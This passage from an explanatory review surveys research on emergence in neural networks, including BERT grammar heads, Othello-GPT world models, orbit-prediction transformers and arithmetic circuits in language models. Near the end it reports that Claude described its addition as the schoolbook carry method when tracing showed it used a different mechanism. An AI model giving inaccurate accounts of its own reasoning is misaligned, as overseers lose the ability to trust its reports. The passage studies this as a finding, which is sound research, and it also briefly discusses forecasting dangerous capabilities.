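Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a table filled with ones, representing equal attention to every token, and $G^*$ is the pattern that attends only to the previous token. The two coefficients are order parameters, and the number of training sequences is the control parameter. With the softmax attention standard in transformers, the loss drops discontinuously at about 300 sequences in their example, in a transition like water boiling. With a simplified "linear" attention, the network begins to attend to all tokens equally in a continuous transition, like a magnet's, and then shifts gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues confirmed this difference in networks trained in the usual way.

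This analysis is rare in deriving the coarse-grained variables for an attention pattern and showing how they change. It covers one head, one layer and one artificial task, so it suggests what researchers might look for in a language model but does not show that they would find it.

### Grammar in BERT

Krakauer and colleagues name a study of grammar, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), as a candidate for real emergence. The researchers trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Once BERT is trained, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, if the word "nests" is hidden, one head may attend mainly to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

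Chen's group measured this structure by checking how often the heads' strongest connections matched the grammatical links in a parsed sentence. They measured ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

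The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The match with grammar rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three runs, and the jumps still appeared when continuous measures were used.

Chen and colleagues then intervened during training by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

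| Attention to grammatical links | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

With a permanent penalty, neither the structure nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump, which is a stronger effect than the delay Barez and colleagues describe. The structure seems necessary for the sudden gain in grammar, but not for all knowledge of grammar, since 67% accuracy is well above chance. Models rewarded during training for having more of the structure were no better at grammar and much worse at predicting words.

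A penalty of this kind could also harm grammar indirectly by making the whole model worse. Chen's group partly addressed this by shifting when the structure formed, and the gain in grammar still came after it. They accept that the cause might be something closely tied to the attention pattern rather than the pattern itself.

The evidence that this case meets the five conditions for emergence is stronger for some conditions than for others. Krakauer and colleagues discuss the case under scaling and compare it to flocking, where collective behaviour appears once there are enough birds. But all of Chen's models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of adding components. The evidence for criticality is better, because both the structure and the ability changed rapidly. Heads that each track one grammatical relation are also plausible "novel bases". There is some evidence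 of generalisation, since scores on other language tasks after brief extra training rose along with the structure.

Compression is more doubtful, because the complexity of the network's representations rose between the jump in structure and the jump in grammar, a period that Chen's group call a memorisation phase. Complexity fell for most of training, including just before the structure formed. Krakauer and colleagues write that the new structure seems to support a description of reduced complexity.

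The harder requirement is that once the coarse-grained variables are known, the details don't improve predictions. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, how closely a model's attention matched grammar did not correlate with its accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. The models may have been too alike for a correlation to show, but the attention score is not yet an effective theory of grammatical ability. The case therefore qualifies as emergence only on the looser reading of the five conditions.

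According to Barez and colleagues' summary, *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) also found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance, before rapid improvement. A test of factual knowledge would not have detected this change during the plateau, much as test accuracy did not detect progress during most of grokking. The result also qualifies the earlier conclusion about memorised biographies, because the machinery for looking up unrelated facts might have a short description even though a list of those facts does not.

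### Patching a skill into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct causal test in language models, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

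Each task was a single piece of text with one correct next token. The four tasks were to copy the end of a repeated string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two named people was the recipient in a sentence. The *point of emergence* is the earliest training step $t$ at which the correct token $y^*$ becomes the model's most likely continuation of the text $x$:

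$$\arg\max_{y}\; p_t(y \mid x) = y^*.$$

On the copying task, all ten models succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Smaller models succeeded with some seeds but not others. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, but the time varied a lot between runs of the same size. Size therefore affected how likely models were to learn copying and how early they did, but there was no sharp size threshold for success.

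The definition is all-or-nothing, but the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, also stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. Olsson's models acquired induction heads over a window only slightly longer than that, so some of these jumps may have been fairly gradual at a finer scale.

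Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. An attention head's output is $SV$, where $S$ holds its weights on each position and $V$ holds the information available at those positions. They ran the later model on the text, recorded $S$ for one head, and patched it into the earlier model, leaving $V$ and everything else unchanged. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that were only shifting weight to the first token, a common default. Finally, they patched as many as 16 of the top heads at once.

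The patches recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model showed the skill sooner than it would have naturally. Patching more heads generally had a larger effect. In the copying task, two of the heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to forming clear previous-token and copying patterns, as in an induction circuit.

This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill because it lacked these attention patterns, and that everything else the task required was already largely in place. But each patch supplies a pattern that the later model computed for one particular text, not the weights needed to find the right place in a new text, so the patched model hasn't acquired a general ability to copy. Baherwani's group also chose the heads by their effect on the same text they used for the final test, which probably makes the effect look somewhat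 larger than it would on a new text.

To study why the patterns take so long to form, the group trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which the researchers knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each output bit depended on whether 3 particular bits out of 16 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in sudden jumps, and in the one they examined closely, two attention heads together began attending to the right inputs for one output bit. When the researchers added a bias towards the correct pattern, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. On a task with 512 cells per state, a network without the bias made no progress in 10,000 training steps, while with the bias the plateau lasted about 100 steps.

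Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find. Intermediate numbers of relevant bits did too, perhaps because there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16 but only 560 ways to choose 3. More attention heads helped, and the group suspects that each head searches separately, so more heads give more chances of success. If this also holds in language models, it would help explain why larger models succeed more often, and why some runs succeed while others that differ only in their seed fail.

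None of this establishes a coarse-graining, meaning a short set of variables with rules that predict what the model will do next. The list of 16 heads shows only where to intervene, and it changes from one example to another. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for one copying example shared an average of only 6 with the top 16 for another. That is more than the one or two expected by chance, but in one model the overlap was just 2. The comparison covers only the seven models that could copy every example tested. All ten had solved the main example, so a single success did not prove a general skill, even at this size.

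To give a coarse-grained account, researchers would need to identify what the different sets of heads have in common and use this to predict which new examples a model will get right. The previous-token and copying patterns are a promising start for copying. For the other tasks, the evidence mostly shows that attention changed in an interpretable way. Baherwani's group acknowledge that the models were small by current standards and the skills elementary.

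### Early warnings found in hindsight

If internal structure forms before a skill shows in behaviour, developers might use it as a warning that a dangerous capability is developing. The attention structure in BERT and the recall circuits for facts both form some time before the skills they support appear. However, Barez and colleagues report that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers had to study the finished mechanism before they knew what to measure, as with the progress measures for modular addition.

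In a retrospective study, researchers start with a skill and find that a certain structure came first, but a forecaster sees a structure and needs to know how often a skill follows, and how soon. That requires counting false alarms, when something changed inside the network but no important skill appeared. A network has so many measurable quantities that some will have changed before almost any event.

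Another limitation of Baherwani's method as a warning system is that it needs a later checkpoint that already has the skill. A lead time measured in one run may also be a poor guide to the next. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and others (2025) in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, with some exceptions, but the timing of individual examples in Baherwani's study varied much more.

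Some of the more successful forecasts rely on behaviour instead. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and others (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the capability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, which let them predict whether the capability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Jones and others (2025) used the highest probabilities of harmful output in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. Researchers have had some success using internal signals to predict the effects of fine-tuning, including whether it will make a model misbehave more broadly.

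Combining the approaches might help developers forecast dangerous capabilities. They could fine-tune a small model until it shows the capability, identify the structure responsible, and then watch for that structure while training a larger model. The forecast would count as a test only if they published the threshold and the expected timing before the larger model showed the skill. It would fail if the larger model reached the same behaviour by another route, just as different networks can learn to add using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

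## Board positions and planetary orbits: do networks model what they predict?

The legal moves in a board game depend on the position, which depends on all the earlier moves. A network that predicts legal moves well might therefore keep track of the board, or it might rely on statistical patterns in the lists of moves it trained on. A *world model* is an internal representation of the process that produced the data. Krakauer and colleagues consider claims about world models the most provocative evidence for emergence in language models, but think that evidence is still incomplete.

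### A network that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move. The network received no description of the board or of what the symbols stood for. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate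 of only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li's group then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, or about one square per board. The same kind of nonlinear probe got more than 25% wrong on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover, even if the probes computed it from traces of the moves.

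To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen disc had switched colour, but left the list of moves as it was. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors after the edit, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

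### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or belonging to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%.

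The two codings contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is. But a disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so working out its colour requires both the owner and the turn. Combining them this way is an "exclusive or", which no weighted sum can compute.

The linear code also made editing much simpler. Adding a single direction to the activations in each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

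### Is the causal evidence weak?

Krakauer and colleagues cite Othello-GPT as a possible example of emergence through compression, but write that there was "only weak evidence" that the representation caused the network to predict legal moves. This is hard to reconcile with the editing experiments. After an edit, the activations represent a different board from the one the listed moves would produce, and the network's predictions follow the edited board. Given the represented board, the history of the game therefore has little further effect on the predictions.

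The result has also held up in later work. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and made nearly perfect edits. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar work on chess, in which editing the represented pieces changed the predicted moves as expected. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. This shows that the representation is common, but adds little evidence about whether it causes the models' predictions.

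The edits show that the network uses the board, but not that it always needs to. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common towards the end. This happened even when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network probably has several ways to find the legal moves.

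### A board assembled from narrow rules

Krakauer and colleagues also caution that the internal model may be less compact than it first seemed. They cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), which describes a unit in the network that implements roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The unit doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The network seems to have many local rules that are usually right and can correct each other, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and use it for every square. Lin's group could not rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm.

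Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each unit, predicting its activation from at most four successive questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 units. Replacing the well-explained units across whole layers with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the units sharply reduced performance.

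But the rules don't explain everything. Singh, Wen and colleagues disabled the units that responded to one of the patterns that can make a square legal. On squares away from the centre, this cut the square's probability by at least 90% in 34% of cases when that pattern made the square legal, compared with 8% when a different pattern did. The effect is specific but far from complete, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

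Whether a board built this way counts as a coarse-graining depends on which part of the process one means. The board itself is a good coarse-graining of the game, because many orders of play lead to the same position, and the position and the player to move determine every legal continuation. The activations also contain a close counterpart of it, which predicts the network's output even after an edit. The board can be a good coarse-graining even though many narrow rules produce it, just as the pressure of a gas is a good variable even though it results from countless separate collisions.

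An 8 × 8 board has 960 patterns that can make a move legal, counting each playable square, direction and number of trapped discs separately. A network with a different unit for each pattern would have a compact representation of the board but no compact procedure for using it. This might be a sensible design for a transformer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight. One comment on Lin and colleagues' work suggests that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do.

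The board representation may also be more compact than 64 separate three-way classifiers suggest. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that the directions for different squares share structure, which they describe by treating the square and its owner as separate components. Krakauer and colleagues' worry about compactness therefore applies more to how the network computes the board than to the resulting representation.

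One would expect narrow rules to fail in unusual positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Li's group reported a much lower error rate, but the two results are compatible because that rate counts only the top prediction. Like the fluid equations, the board is an approximate description, and it fits the network better in some conditions than in others.

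### When the training games are different

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board.

According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and others (2024) showed from behaviour alone that a network trained on championship games had a poor model of the board. It would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another that led to the same position. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced contained illegal moves. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

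Here the behavioural and internal evidence agree. The behavioural test was informative because it compared different histories that lead to the same state, which an average over ordinary games doesn't do.

### The inductive-bias test

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a more general test. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who thinks in terms of board positions, for example, will assume that whatever holds for one route to a position also holds for another route to it. For Othello, the test works as follows:

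1. Choose the world model to test for. Here it is the rule that turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 lists of moves with the labels of the boards they lead to.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on these examples, then record its predictions for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Check whether lists that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and whether lists that lead to different boards get predictions that vary independently.

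The labels are random, so there is no right answer for a board that wasn't among the examples. The test measures only whether the network bases its answers on the board. Each of the two scores in the last step is 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect score for consistency.

### Orbits without Newton's law

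Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also apply to many other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.)

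In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so the labels in this version of the test were simple functions of the state instead of random zeros and ones. The researchers compared the network's extrapolations with those of a reference model that received the true state. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

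They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers found a different law in each of five samples of the network's predictions. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of the reference model.

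The five different formulas don't show that the network contains five laws, because if the predictions are poor, a flexible search will find some odd formula that roughly fits each sample. The comparison with the reference model is better evidence, because it shows that a learner that knew the state could do the task.

Ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the lack of a general model here, but a better behavioural test did. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence against an emergent capability, even if it can't establish one.

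### The same test on Othello

The Othello results are harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network, with and without initial training on Othello, and also trained each one on three simpler tasks that depend on the board. The transformer's results were:

| Measure | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same prediction (score) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
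| Different boards, independent predictions (score) | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Which colour has more discs (accuracy) | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half (accuracy) | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Whether black has more discs on the edges (accuracy) | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Judged by the bias scores, learning Othello made the transformer no better at recognising identical boards and worse at telling different boards apart. But learning Othello clearly helped it with all three tasks that require knowledge of the board.

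Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better bias scores did better on these tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives about −0.5, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, which match the published sizes. Networks with better bias scores therefore tended to do worse, although much of the last correlation comes from an untrained network with an extreme score. This doesn't affect the results for orbits, but in Othello the bias scores seem to be a poor guide to how much a network has learned about the board.

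The transformer was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, which helps to explain the discrepancy. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Other networks that Vafa's group trained to draw the board often got squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

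The set of legal moves is an incomplete coarse-graining of the board, because two boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones next turn. A network that predicts legal moves throughout a game therefore needs more information than this set contains, and probes recovered nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT. Both results could be true of a single network, which might represent the board in its middle layers and the legal moves more prominently near the output, where a little further training could most easily use them. Nobody appears to have tested this by running probes, edits and the bias test on the same network.

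A low score therefore shows only that the network doesn't readily extrapolate from a world model under a particular training recipe, not that it lacks one. The scores depend a good deal on the recipe. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's two scores were 0.86 and 0.36, and with 500 examples they were 0.58 and 0.85. A high score wouldn't show whether the network had learned a general algorithm or a bag of heuristics. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, researchers also have to specify the world model in advance, so the test can't discover one that nobody has thought of.

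### Kepler instead of Newton

The choice of world model matters especially for orbits. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so ellipses were enough to predict their paths, and the training task didn't require Newton's law. A network could fail the test and still have a good general model of a different kind.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of this, along with a more mundane problem. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear direction in its representations matched the true coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents distances this inaccurately is unlikely to learn how force depends on distance.

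Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for force was about 0.999. Liu's group call this a phase transition between a Keplerian and a Newtonian model, with the number of positions as the control parameter. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better, so choosing a network by its prediction score would have favoured the one with the less general physics.

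The Newtonian result needs some caution. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that receives only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ has to work out $\mathbf{a}$, or something equivalent, to predict well. But the equation also makes $\mathbf{a}$ a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could therefore find the components of the force in any accurate network that still holds the last two positions alongside its prediction, whether or not it had calculated a force. Editing the represented force, as in the Othello experiments, would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which is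 what the inductive-bias test could help to check.

### Where the dispute stands

As of 2026, researchers broadly agree that networks can learn to represent the hidden state behind a sequence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for instance, treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. Researchers disagree more about how general such models are and how a network computes and uses them. Cao and colleagues could tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether a move was legal and which kind of rule an illegal move broke, but they leave open whether this information influences what the network does.

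A compact internal model can also form without a jump in either behaviour or representation. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps a running probability for each state. As training went on, these probabilities became steadily easier to read from the activations, and the networks' predictions steadily improved. This shows only a correlation, and in one much longer run the match with the ideal probabilities eventually got slightly worse.

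## Arithmetic in language models: an algorithm or many learned rules

Othello-GPT trained only on lists of moves, whereas language models train on text that includes worked sums, price lists and schoolbook explanations of carrying. A language model could therefore learn to add in several ways, which makes arithmetic a good test of the suggestion that extensive training amounts to programming a capability into a network.

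### Three senses of "programmed"

Training could store the answers to particular sums. It could build up many narrow rules that each cover some sums, such as "if both numbers are even, so is the answer". Or it could produce a general procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. These possibilities predict different things:

| | Stored answers | Narrow rules | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
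| Sums that were not in the training text | Mostly wrong | Right where enough rules apply | Right |
| Typical mistakes | No arithmetical pattern | Answers that fit some of the rules | A slip in one step, such as a missed carry |
| Effect of disabling a small part | Particular sums fail | Sums that fit one pattern get worse | Every sum that needs that step fails |

The boundary between an algorithm and a set of learned rules isn't sharp. The school method of addition relies on a memorised table of 100 one-digit sums, and a large enough set of rules would cover every case. It is more useful to ask how many separate pieces a description of the model's arithmetic needs, and how well that description predicts what the model does.

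### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. The models were Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. All four treat a number in this range as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step.

Activation patching on Llama3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. The multilayer perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured as the correct answer's score relative to the highest score. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of those later layers were enough to keep performance high.

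Many of these units respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with those of dozens of wrong ones. Other units respond to a number's remainder after division, to a particular digit or to two equal numbers. Suppose one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours even numbers and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three, and a fourth rule favouring 130 to 160 would single out 158.

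To classify a unit, Nikankin's group compared the questions that activated it most with the questions that a proposed rule would pick out. If at least 60% matched, they assigned the rule to the unit. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. The 60% threshold is easier to meet by chance for broad rules than for narrow ones. For example, half of all questions have an even first number, so a unit unaffected by evenness would match that rule about 50% of the time.

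The ablations are therefore better evidence. Disabling all the units assigned to one rule cut accuracy on questions that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other questions. For each question, the group also disabled only the units whose rules should apply to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of units whose rules didn't apply. One would expect this if many overlapping rules contribute to each answer. However, the 96% figure is for the whole circuit, and the group give no equivalent figure for the named rules alone.

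The rules accumulated gradually in Pythia-6.9B. At each checkpoint from step 23,000 to step 143,000, the units that would remain at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the rules were the main mechanism from early on and did not replace another one. But they chose step 23,000 as their first checkpoint because the model was already fairly good at arithmetic by then, so they could have missed an abrupt start or an earlier mechanism.

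### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers built a more interpretable substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons out of *features*, patterns of activation that each respond to some property of the text. They could then trace which features influence which others.

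They found several paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

No step carries a 1, because the estimate of the size already includes it. The estimate can also be fairly rough. If the model chose the nearest number with the right last digit, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would give the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong by 10.

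When the researchers then suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the two paths are real and partly separable, but this description of them is incomplete.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside ordinary sums. It is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This reuse is a good sign of generalisation, one of the five conditions for emergence, and a stored answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't produce it.

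When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found that Claude had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating in a single step. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about its mechanism. This may not hold when a model writes out its working before it answers, because it can put each carry into the text and read it back.

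Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artefacts of the tools.

### Numbers on a helix

While Anthropic traced the steps of a calculation, Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how models represent numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

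Their proposal combines a straight line with four circles. The representation of a number $a$ depends on nine quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A line plus one circle traces out a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition. For 36 + 59, this gives:

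| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise would confuse 95 with 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so that circle identifies the last digit more reliably. All four circles repeat every 100, so only the straight line can separate 95 from 195.

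Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by activation patching in GPT-J. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those of the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Patching in only the nine-quantity approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using the nine directions that statistically best summarise the activations raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, it had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit anything.

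Circles may be useful because they tolerate noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J's activations that tracked the numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

In GPT-J, layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer, but the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two original helices. They suspect this step uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which probably uses other methods as well.

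### How far the accounts agree

All three accounts describe an answer as the number that satisfies several partial constraints, some on its size and some on its remainder. They also place most of the calculation in the multilayer perceptrons at the last position. Several of Nikankin's rules could be descriptions of how individual units use the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important units as lines and waves with the helix's periods, and these approximations preserved roughly 75% of the real units' performance.

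The dispute over whether to call this an algorithm is therefore partly about the level of description, as with the Clock and the Pizza. But the accounts don't fully reduce to each other. One unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and some of Claude's features respond to sums that begin with particular digits. The helix's four periods don't explain either.

The helix also has a limited range. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100. Nikankin's group found that GPT-J got only 23% of additions right when the numbers went up to 300, compared with 80.5% for numbers below 100. The prompts also differed, so the change in representation may not explain the whole gap, but a general procedure for addition should not do so much worse on slightly larger numbers.

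*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the earlier results in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, which gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a core of units that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the core units' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

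This is good evidence that the formats share machinery, but weaker evidence about how that machinery works. The copied activations come from the layers where probes can already decode the answer, so the patch may only be delivering the right answer to the failed run. However, the shared units generally followed the same kinds of rule in each format, which a table of memorised strings would not explain.

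### What the training text can show

Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy with its training text. If a model had a fully general procedure for arithmetic, its accuracy wouldn't depend on how common the numbers in a question were in that text. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that accuracy did depend on this for GPT-J and related models, whose training text is public. On some numerical tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for questions with the most common 10% of terms than for those with the rarest 10%.

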